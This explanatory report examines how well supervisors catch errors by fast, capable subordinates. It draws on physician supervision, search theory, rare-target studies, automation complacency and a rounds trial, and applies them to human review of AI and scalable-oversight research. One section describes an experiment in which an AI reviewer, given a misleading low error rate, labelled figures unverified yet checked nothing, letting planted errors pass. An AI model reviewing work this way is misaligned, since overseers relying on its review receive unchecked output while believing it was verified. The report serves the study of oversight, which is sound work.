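# How well supervisors catch the errors of fast, capable subordinates, and what this means for human review of AI

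## Supervision, review and how their success is measured

In supervision, one person does a piece of work and another, the supervisor, answers for it and can correct it before or after it takes effect. Hospitals, audit firms, pharmacies and software companies depend on supervision, partly because they have more skilled work than their senior people can do, and partly because juniors learn by doing. Much of the correcting happens through review, in which someone reads finished work and either passes it or changes it. The same person often supervises and reviews, but a pharmacist who checks a colleague's labels is only a reviewer.

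People now review a great deal of AI-generated work, from computer code to medical reports, and plans to rely on AI often include a promise that a person will check the output. This resembles the older arrangement in which senior staff check the work of juniors. Hospitals have defined their version of it in detail, so this section starts with their terms.

### One patient and two doctors

In an invented but ordinary case, a 74-year-old man arrives at an emergency department at nine in the evening, short of breath. A resident (a qualified doctor in specialist training, called an intern in the first year) spends an hour and a half on him. She takes his history, listens to his chest, orders an X-ray and blood tests, and reads his old notes. She settles on pneumonia, plans an antibiotic and arranges a bed. Then she phones the attending physician, the fully trained hospital doctor who supervises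 her (a consultant in Britain), and summarizes the case in three minutes. He asks about the man's kidneys, learns that they are working poorly, lowers the dose of the antibiotic and approves the rest of the plan. The next morning he sees the patient on the ward round, listens to the man's chest himself and leaves the plan unchanged.

The attending caught one error, the dose, but it is much harder to know whether he missed another. Suppose the man's ankles were swollen, which might point to heart failure, and the resident either didn't notice or didn't think it worth mentioning. The attending had only her account over the phone, so he couldn't have considered the swelling.

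Real hospitals have more layers of supervision. At night, a senior resident often supervises the juniors. *Entrustment of the on-call senior medical resident role* divides that job into five tasks: overseeing the care of admitted patients, briefing, case review, documentation and preparing the handover.

 Checking a junior's conclusions is one item on that list, and it competes with the others for the same night.

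An attending and a resident may disagree about whether a phone call between them changed the patient's care. Farnan and Martin (2018), in *Clinical Supervision and the Learning Environment*, report a survey from a teaching service in Chicago in which 21% of attendings, but only 10% of residents, said that the attending's input had changed the plan of care. So the number of corrections a survey finds depends partly on whether it asks supervisors or the people they supervise.

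### The official levels of supervision

American concern with supervising residents stems largely from the death of Libby Zion, an 18-year-old who died in a New York hospital in 1984 after an intern and a resident treated her overnight. According to Farnan and Martin, the Bell Commission of 1987 made better supervision a major recommendation, but the reforms that followed are better known for limiting working hours.

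The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US residency programs, now sorts supervision into three levels. The definitions in ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) turn on where the supervising physician is and when he or she looks at the work:

- Under direct supervision, the supervisor is physically with the resident for the key parts of the encounter, or follows it live over a video or similar link where the specialty allows that. An attending who stands at the operating table during a Caesarean delivery is supervising directly.
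- Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is neither watching nor listening, but is immediately available for guidance and can step in to supervise directly. An attending anesthesiologist who moves between several operating rooms works this way.
- Oversight means that the supervisor reviews the care after the resident has delivered it, and gives feedback. The usual example is the morning round after a resident's night on call.

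In the invented case, the phone call belongs to indirect supervision and the morning round to oversight.

First-year residents must start under direct supervision. After that, the program director sets the level of supervision based on the resident's ability and each patient's needs, so one resident may work under two levels on the same day. The attending remains ultimately responsible. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), a proposed revision that would take effect in July 2028, keeps the three levels and adds a requirement that each program maintain a written supervision policy.

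Weaker residents and sicker patients get closer supervision, so comparing error rates at two levels of supervision can be a misleading test of whether it works. A hospital might find more errors under the closer level even if the supervision was helping.

### What supervisors actually do

The official levels leave out most of what supervisors do. Kennedy and colleagues described some of the rest after watching twelve teaching teams in two Canadian teaching hospitals for a total of 216 hours. They used "clinical oversight" to mean what supervisors do to make sure patients get good care, which is much broader than ACGME's "oversight", meaning review after the fact. Their scheme, which Farnan and Martin also teach, has four kinds of activity.

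Routine oversight is planned, such as the daily round or a scheduled talk about each patient in a clinic. Responsive oversight starts when something about the patient or the trainee worries the supervisor. In one of the Canadian cases, a team wanted to send home a man with severe lung disease because he was up and about and going outside to smoke. But his blood results looked terrible, and the mismatch bothered the attending, who went back and examined him carefully.

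Sometimes the situation is beyond the trainee, and the supervisor takes over as the patient's doctor. Kennedy and colleagues call this direct patient care. They saw an attending fetch and inject a drug for a patient whose heart had begun to race, while the senior resident kept talking to her. (Strictly, they place this beyond oversight, since the supervisor is no longer supervising.)

Backstage oversight is the kind the trainee doesn't know about, such as an attending looking up laboratory results from home. It seems to be common. In a survey of attendings in Chicago that Farnan and Martin describe, 57 of 59 used the electronic record remotely. When they looked on their own, 92% said they had at least once found information that the team had not passed on, and 25% said this happened at least three times a week. These are the attendings' own estimates from one hospital, and the 92% includes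 anyone who found such information only once. Still, they suggest that residents' summaries regularly leave things out, as in the case of the swollen ankles, and that a supervisor who relies on the summary alone won't see what is missing.

A related weakness of responsive oversight is that it needs a trigger. The attending in the lung case had blood results that clashed with the team's account. A wrong but consistent account would have given him less reason to get up and look.

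### Counting errors and catches

To judge whether supervision succeeds, one has to keep several quantities apart:

- The error rate is the share of pieces of work that contain an error before review.
- The detection rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds.
- An escaped error is one that passes review and reaches the patient, client or user.
- A false alarm is correct work that the reviewer marks as wrong.
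- The discrepancy rate is the share of a trainee's reports that the supervisor changes.

The discrepancy rate, which hospitals can calculate from their records, counts only what the supervisor changed, so it leaves out any trainee errors the supervisor didn't catch. The table shows two invented hospitals. At each, a trainee writes 100 reports and a supervisor reviews them all. For simplicity, no report has more than one error and there are no false alarms.

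| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an error before review | 5 | 20 |
| Errors the supervisor corrects | 4 | 4 |
| Escaped errors | 1 | 16 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Discrepancy rate | 4% | 4% |

The supervisors at Hospital A and Hospital B both change four reports in a hundred, so their records look the same. Hospital A has a good trainee and a careful supervisor, while Hospital B's trainee makes four times as many errors and the supervisor misses most of them.

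If *e* is the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct reports that the reviewer wrongly changes, then the discrepancy rate is *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, and the share of reports that go out with an error is *e* × (1 − *d*). When *f* is zero, a 5% error rate with 80% detection and a 20% error rate with 20% detection both give a discrepancy rate of 4%. The discrepancy rate alone therefore can't determine *e* and *d*, let alone *f* as well. If three of the four changes in Hospital A were false alarms, its supervisor would have found one error in five, no better than the supervisor in Hospital B.

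A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is useless, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. The same reviewer's detection rate may also change with the time available and how often errors occur.

Measuring the detection rate requires some knowledge of the errors from a source other than the reviewer. Experimenters can plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewer finds, or use questions whose answers they already know. Hospitals can ask another expert to read the same scan, or wait to see what happens to the patient. What the reviewer sees first also matters. In an independent check, the reviewer reaches a judgement before seeing the subordinate's. The attending on the phone heard "pneumonia" before deciding whether to agree, so his check wasn't independent.

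### Scalable oversight

AI researchers also face a shortage of supervisors' attention. To train an AI system, someone or something has to judge how well it is doing, and human judgement is slow and costly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists this as one of five practical safety problems. Its abstract calls the problem "scalable supervision" and describes an objective "too expensive to evaluate frequently". In this problem, the supervisor can tell good work from bad but can't check it often enough.

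*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough to judge how someone else did them. The paper proposes iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model being trained, and combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers so that it learns to do alone what the person and the copies did together, and the next round starts with the improved model. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate the person's decisions.

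Christiano and colleagues experimented on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, which were far simpler than economic policy. A hand-written program stood in for the human. They acknowledged that these experiments couldn't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

By 2022, the emphasis had moved from the supervisor's time to the supervisor's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) cites both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behavior as reasons for the field. Usage still varies. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) refers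 to human "or otherwise weak" evaluators, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. For human review, the useful definition is methods meant to let people judge and correct AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided.

Such methods are hard to test, because when nobody can check the work, there is no way to tell whether the method succeeded. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) credits Ajeya Cotra with a way round this, which she proposed in 2021 under the name "sandwiching". The experimenters pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less expert group then tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the result only at the end. For instance, people who can't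 program might try to supervise a model that writes code.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type, in which people answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did better than the assistant alone and better than they had unaided. Recchia and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and concluded that part of the gain probably came from things the participants knew and the model didn't.

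### Why look at human supervisors

Most of this research is about protocols, and relatively little is about how a person reviews a large amount of AI output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI work, and no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

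Hospitals and firms have long experience with supervisors who have less time than their subordinates and often see only the result of the work. The attending spent minutes on a case that took the resident an hour and a half. An audit partner can't redo the audit, and a senior engineer who reviews a change to a program often sees the finished code without the false starts that led to it. A person who reviews an AI system's work is in much the same position, usually with a faster subordinate.

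The comparison is limited because an attending normally knows more medicine than a resident, whereas scalable oversight is about systems that may know more than their supervisors. People may also treat a machine differently from a junior colleague. Recchia and colleagues discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. They also note that reviewers may assume a system is very capable simply because someone is paying them to evaluate it.

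This report is about how well supervisors catch the errors of fast, capable subordinates, and what that implies for human review of AI. For people supervising people, the questions are whether closer supervision lowers the error rate, what share of errors reviewers find, and which kinds they miss. Another question is whether the same holds when the subordinate is an AI system. The evidence comes from trials, second readings, experiments with planted errors and records of everyday work. These measure different things, so a high figure from one and a low figure from another need not conflict. The remaining question is which assumptions behind human review of capable AI hold up against this evidence, and which are still untested.

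## What models of checking predict when work is fast and seldom wrong

The number of errors that get past review depends on how much work there is, as well as on how often the work is wrong and how well the reviewer checks it:

escaped errors = pieces of work × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

In a hypothetical office, a junior finishes 20 pieces of work a day and gets 10% of them wrong. Her supervisor catches 70% of the errors, so she makes two errors a day and the supervisor misses an average of 0.6. The office then switches to a faster source, which produces 400 pieces a day and gets only 2% of them wrong. The supervisor has the same hours for review and now catches 30% of the errors. The new source makes eight errors a day, and the supervisor misses an average of 5.6.

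Each piece of work is now safer to use, because 1.4% of the pieces that leave the office contain an error, down from 3%. But more than nine times as many errors leave the office each day. To get back to 0.6 errors a day, the supervisor would have to catch 92.5% of the errors in twenty times as much work, or the source would have to be wrong only about once in 470 pieces.

Whether the rate per piece or the total matters more depends on what the extra work is for. If the 400 pieces are reports on scans that would otherwise have waited for months, the rate is a fair measure. The total matters more if they are changes to one computer program, where a single bad change can let an attacker in.

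The 30% in this example is an assumption. If the supervisor has 200 minutes a day for review, the time available for each piece has fallen from ten minutes to thirty seconds. A theory of checking has to explain how many errors a reviewer finds in a given time and how much time is worth spending.

### How long a sensible reviewer checks

The mathematics comes from Bernard Koopman, who wrote a report on search for the US Navy in 1946 and worked out in 1957 how best to divide a limited searching effort. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies it to people who check AI drafts. Lijo is an independent researcher, and the paper is a preprint from October 2026. The model needs five quantities:

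- *q* is the error rate (*e* in the earlier formulas).
- *V* is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking the piece.
- *κ* (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once the reviewer has found it.
- *c* is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, and it is larger than *R*. Often someone else pays it.

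Suppose that an error, if there is one, is equally likely to come to light in any minute of checking. Then the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*)

When *κ* is 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The reviewer finds fewer errors with each extra minute because fewer remain. In the invented office, catching 70% in ten minutes implies a *κ* of about 8.3. At that rate, a reviewer would find only about 6% of errors in thirty seconds, so the assumed 30% was generous.

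Another minute of checking is worth spending if it saves more than a minute later. After *V* minutes, the chance that the piece is wrong and the reviewer hasn't yet noticed is *q* × exp(−*V*/*κ*). The chance of finding the error in the next minute is roughly that figure divided by *κ*, and a find saves *c* − *R* minutes. The reviewer should therefore stop when

*q* × exp(−*V*/*κ*) × (*c* − *R*)/*κ* = 1

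Solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

*V*\* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

The threshold *q*† is the error rate below which even the first minute of checking is not worthwhile. If *q* is below *q*†, the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's main example, *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to five subordinates.

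| Error rate before review | Best checking time | Detection rate | Work that goes out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column hardly changes because, under the stopping rule, the reviewer always stops when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to *q*†, whatever it was at the start. With a better subordinate, the reviewer reaches that point sooner, so the work is finished faster but is no less likely to contain an error. The chance of a remaining error falls further only when the subordinate is so good that the reviewer doesn't check at all.

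A reviewer's detection rate can therefore fall without the reviewer becoming careless. In the table, the reviewer who finds 15% of errors follows the same rule as the one who finds 96%, and the same share of each one's work goes out with errors. But if one handles twenty times as much work as the other, that reviewer misses twenty times as many errors.

The model also assumes that the reviewer always has enough time. With Lijo's numbers, checking the junior's 20 pieces takes about four hours a day, which is feasible, but checking the faster source's 400 pieces would take about 29 hours a day.

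In this model, faster checking reduces the share of work that goes out wrong. If sources or tests let the reviewer find errors in half the time, *κ* falls to 2.5 and that share falls to 0.42%. Raising the stakes for the reviewer has a similar effect, and lowering them has the opposite effect. A reviewer who cared about only a tenth of the harm an error does later would act as if *c* were 60. The threshold would then be 10%, and he would accept without checking the work of a junior who was wrong one time in ten.

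Several of these results depend on the model's assumptions. It assumes that each piece of work contains at most one error, that the reviewer raises no false alarms, and that he decides in advance how long to look. If he instead stops at the first error he finds, Lijo calculates that slightly more of the better subordinate's reviewed work goes out wrong: 0.84% when the error rate is 2%, compared with 0.60% when it is 30%. With other plausible search curves, the logarithmic formula fails and the escape rate varies with the error rate.

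To skip checking safely, someone also has to know that the error rate is below the threshold. Lijo calculates that showing this with 95% confidence requires checking 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no errors. So an organization can't safely stop reviewing until it has reviewed carefully for a long time.

### The cost of trusting too much

The reviewer decides how long to check based on the error rate he believes in, which may be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 10% and he thinks it is 1%. He checks each piece for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of the work goes out wrong instead of 0.85%. He initially saves about 12 minutes per piece on checking and repairs, but after counting the time later lost to the extra errors, he has a net loss of 33.5 minutes per piece.

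In general, the loss is *κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*), where *m* is the factor by which the reviewer underestimates the error rate, as long as he still checks a little. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes, all of it to unnecessary checking. So a suspicious reviewer loses much less than a trusting one, although a manager who measured only review time would prefer the trusting one. Whether or not the curve is exponential, a reviewer who expects fewer errors has less reason to look for them.

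Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. Each draft was a short brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, taken from filings newer than the AI systems' training data. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and a full check took nine lookups. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes spent and each missed error as ten hours lost, so a full check was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

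When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in jumps, whereas the formula predicts a gradual rise. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% and above it always made all nine.

Misleading the reviewer about the error rate had a large effect. Lijo used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer always checked and no error escaped. When they gave a rate of 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs went out wrong. When the instructions also warned it to treat the claimed record as unverified, seven went out wrong. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a planted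 error, it corrected the error, so the only errors that escaped were ones it had not looked up.

The experiment tested one AI system following instructions that stated its costs, so it gives no direct evidence about people. It also could not test whether the escape rate is flat, because nine lookups always found the error. For people, no experiment tests the whole model, but there is evidence on its parts.

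### People miss rare errors

In the search model, reviewers find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because they sensibly spend less time looking. Experiments on visual search suggest that this isn't the only cause. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people miss a target more often when it appears in few of the displays they search, even though they can look at each display for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

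The closest test in real professional work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases in the daily workload had cancer. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory.

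Each of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, but only seven were found by all six.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient would be called back because of their decisions, which may have made them more willing to report a suspected cancer. In the clinic, each test case had only one reader, so Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole practice as a single observer. They point out that the ideal experiment is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer. They also think it unlikely that radiologists tried less hard with patients who appeared to be real.

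Part of the effect may be that radiologists demand more evidence before calling a faint sign cancer when disease is rare. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be chance. Earlier laboratory work by David Gur and colleagues found that the frequency of disease didn't change how well radiologists could tell diseased cases from healthy ones overall. Demanding more evidence is often reasonable, since most faint signs are nothing when disease is rare. But if reviewers of AI output do the same, they would dismiss doubts about a reliable system's draft that would have led them to correct a sloppy junior's.

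A reviewer's chance of catching an error may depend more on how rare that kind of error is than on how often the work is wrong overall. Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players spotted these very rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) finds that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Some of the gap may be because players had less practice at recognizing the rare items. Still, a subordinate with a 2% error rate might make a particular type of error only once in a thousand pieces of work, and the reviewer may be very bad at finding that type.

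Later studies disagree more about what causes the low-prevalence effect than about whether it occurs. In one set of laboratory searches, people who could correct their last response often caught the target they had just missed, which suggests that some misses were hasty key presses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers.

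Dewis, Hout and colleagues offered a new explanation in June 2026, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analyzed data from 60 people who had each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After one search in four, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. As in older experiments, people missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses, most of this difference was associated with mind wandering. The explanation may not apply to professionals, because the study relied on people's own reports of their thoughts in a dull online task, and its 10% target rate is high compared with cancer screening.

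If it does, the search model has a problem with *V* itself. When Dewis and colleagues' participants were mind wandering, they took longer to decide that no target was there and were less accurate. So the time a reviewer spends with a document open isn't necessarily spent checking it.

### Machines that are always equally reliable

Research on cockpit automation has examined whether people notice how reliable a machine is and adjust their checking. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults did three tasks in a flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. They knew that the computer sometimes missed a fault and that they had to catch the ones it missed.

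For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at 14 of every 16 faults caught for some people and 9 of 16 for others. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The group with varying reliability was soon catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the group with constant reliability stayed at a much lower rate. When the automation failed completely for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

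Contrary to the search model's prediction, it made no significant difference whether the steady computer was good or bad. A reviewer following the formula would have watched the computer that missed seven faults in 16 much more closely than the one that missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that people form an early view of a machine that behaves consistently and then stop revising it. But with only six people at each steady level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

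In a later paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, three of the same researchers (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. People with the steady computer did substantially worse after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the computer's reliability made no difference. What the researchers called complacency thus appeared only when other work competed for attention, as it does for most reviewers.

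Other studies show that people adjust their checking to reliability much as the model predicts. A meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) found that people verify an automated system's advice more often when the system performs worse. In Schuler's own experiments, participants who got feedback after every decision moved toward the theoretically best amount of checking. They also accepted some loss of accuracy on one task to spend more attention on another.

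Feedback may explain part of the difference, although Parasuraman's participants also got some, because a gauge returned to normal when they caught a fault. Reviewers in ordinary work often get less. If nobody tells a reviewer about the errors he passed, he sees only how seldom he finds one, and he can easily take his own low detection rate as a sign that the subordinate is reliable. Whether a run of correct suggestions makes doctors accept a wrong one is a separate question, and answering it requires planted errors.

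### Faster reading

The search model also predicts that a hurried reviewer misses more errors. A reviewer who misses 10% of them at normal speed should miss about 32% (the square root of 0.1) when given half the time.

In a small pilot experiment, five attending radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They had 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse when reading faster. The rise from 10% to 27% is in the range the model suggests, but the comparison is loose because the experiment measured misses per scan rather than the share of findings missed.

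Hospital records give a different impression. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of past scans in which radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on 27 CT scans with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on control scans. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was significant. This doesn't refute the experiment. Radiologists probably slow down for difficult scans, which also produce more errors, so difficulty can hide the harm from haste. The samples of 27 and 30 were also too small to settle much.

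Studies of software review have larger data sets. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers whose method included reviewing their own designs and code. Faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects, even after adjusting for the developer's ability and other factors. Reviews at the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

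Even slow, deliberate review left a large share of defects in place. Kemerer and Paulk's figures may understate what a colleague would find, since people reviewing their own code tend to miss the same errors they missed when writing it. But review at the recommended speed is far too slow to keep up with a fast coding system. If such a system wrote 8,000 lines in a day, one person reading 200 lines an hour would need 40 hours to review them.

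More time helps only up to a point. In an analysis of inspections at the telecommunications company Lucent, reviewers' preparation effort affected the number of defects they found more than the size of the document did, but the gains from more preparation levelled off. The exponential curve also flattens as it approaches 100%, but real reviewers may level off well below that because some errors are invisible to them.

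### When the checker shares the worker's view

The attending in section 1 might have talked to the resident for an hour without learning about the swollen ankles. In the search model, a reviewer can find any error by looking long enough, so the model doesn't account for cases like this.

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have a simple way to allow for dependence between two people's failures. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human reliability gives a formula for each of five levels of dependence. Each formula gives the chance that a second person fails after the first has failed, where *N* is the chance that the second person would fail when working alone. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas to a checker who would miss 10% or 1% of errors when working alone.

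| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses the error | If *N* is 10% | If *N* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 14.5% | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 23% | 15% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 55% | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Each formula is a weighted average. Under high dependence, the checker is certain to repeat the failure in half of the cases and does as well as he would alone in the other half. Under low dependence, he is certain to repeat it in one case out of 20. The last two columns are so close together under high dependence because a checker who is ten times better alone is barely better when he shares the worker's view.

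Adding checkers helps less when each depends on the person before. Two independent checkers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%. If the dependence is high, the first misses 55% of errors and the second misses 55% of those, so together they miss about 30%.

These numbers are conventions more than measurements, since Swain and Guttmann chose the weights by judgement and an analyst has to judge which level fits a case. The formulas show how quickly a second check can lose its value, but a hospital can't use them to measure how dependent its supervisors are on its residents.

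Visual-search experiments give some idea of how often misses repeat, though in these the same person looks twice. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people missed the same target in the same display both times almost twice as often as chance would predict (12.8% against 6.8%). For simpler searches, Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite evidence that misses are largely random, since missing a T among Ls once tended not to change the chance of missing it again. The mammography results seem to include both kinds of miss. The seven cancers that all six laboratory readers found seem to have been missed through lapses, and a second reader would probably have caught them, but some of the other eight may have been hard for anyone to find.

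Neither experiment covers the dependence that arises when a supervisor hears the subordinate's conclusion first or relies on the same incomplete notes. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI system it checks, and the extent of this overlap has to be measured.

Dependence changes what the search model predicts. Suppose the reviewer can't see half of the errors however long he looks, and the rest follow Lijo's numbers. With a 10% error rate, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 8.9, because there are fewer errors he can find. The work then goes out with the 5% of errors he can't see, plus the usual 0.85% that he could have seen but missed. If the subordinate improves to a 2% error rate, the total falls from 5.85% to 1.85%. A better subordinate does make the finished work cleaner in this case, because it contains fewer of the errors that longer review can't catch.

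## Error rates under closer and looser supervision of trainee physicians

If supervisors catch errors by looking at trainees' work, closer supervision should leave fewer errors. Hospital records can mislead on this question because harder cases get closer supervision. A randomized trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide which patients get it. If the difference in error rates is then larger than chance would explain, the supervision probably caused it.

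### Attendings on the morning round

Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, compared two levels of supervision in a nine-month trial on the general medical service of a large teaching hospital. Twenty-two attendings each worked under both, in random order. Under closer supervision, the attending joined the residents' work rounds, where the team discusses the patients already on the ward and decides what to do next. Under standard supervision, the attending was available but did not join them. Because every attending worked both ways, a few unusually careful ones couldn't skew the comparison.

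Standard supervision was still substantial. Attendings saw new admissions with the residents, according to the trial's registration on MedPath, *The Effect of Intensive Inpatient Attending Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*. They also discussed the established patients and examined them independently, according to Physician's Weekly. In ACGME's terms, the trial compared direct supervision of one part of the day's work with a mixture of indirect supervision and oversight.

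Five research nurses looked for errors by searching medical records, incident reports, pharmacy reports and pharmacy paging logs, and by asking the ward nurses to report problems. Four physicians then classified each suspected incident without knowing which kind of supervision the patient's team had. They counted both preventable harm to a patient and near misses as medical errors.

The trial covered 1,259 patients, who spent 5,772 days in the hospital. The table gives the main results. Each survey figure is the share of respondents who answered favorably.

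| | Standard supervision | Attending on work rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Minutes spent discussing established patients | 202 | 202 |
| Minutes that interns spoke | 64 | 55 |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| Senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care highly | 80% | 100% |

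The error rate was 15% lower when the attending physician joined rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .21). If the attending's presence had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

Finn and colleagues claimed only that the attending's presence on rounds did not significantly reduce the error rate. Some readers went further and concluded that closer supervision doesn't work. Becker's Hospital Review ran the headline *Closer supervision of resident physicians doesn’t curb medical errors, study finds*. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician at the University of Utah, wrote in a summary for colleagues that the attending's presence "does not improve patient safety".

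The data are compatible with a large benefit from closer supervision. The 95% confidence interval was 85.8 to 133.7 errors under standard supervision and 76.9 to 104.0 under closer supervision. If the two rates are treated as independent, the true effect could range from roughly 35% fewer errors to 10% more. Having supervisors join rounds therefore probably doesn't halve the number of errors, but a reduction of a fifth or a quarter would fit the results well. If the true reduction is 15%, a trial of this kind would need about five times as many patient-days to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

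The way the trial counted errors may also have hidden some of the benefit. If an attending on rounds corrects a wrong dose before the patient takes it, and the correction leaves a trace in the record, the nurses may count a near miss. The total is then the same as if the patient had taken the drug and come to harm. The nurses could also miss errors that nobody had noticed. They could find a wrong dose in a pharmacy log, but they would have had trouble finding swollen ankles that no doctor had written down. The trial's total therefore mixes errors that people caught with errors that they noticed too late, and the trial gives neither a detection rate nor a count of escaped errors.

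Deaths, transfers to intensive care and lengths of stay didn't differ either, but these are blunt measures in a trial of this size.

The attendings thought their presence helped. All 20 who answered the survey rated the quality of care highly when they had joined rounds, compared with 16 of 20 when they hadn't. They may have been right, since the error rate also tended to be lower when they joined. But their impression is weak evidence, because attendings see the errors they correct on rounds and can't know which ones they would have corrected anyway when they examined the patient later.

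Rounds took just as long when the attending physician joined them, but interns spoke for nine minutes less. This could matter for safety as well as teaching, because interns often know things about a patient that the attending doesn't. An attending who joins rounds can see more for himself, but he may hear less of what the interns know. The trial didn't measure whether attendings missed information this way.

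Ciarkowski points out that the trial took place at a single hospital whose program emphasizes residents' autonomy. Residents used to running rounds on their own may have less need for an attending to be present than residents elsewhere.

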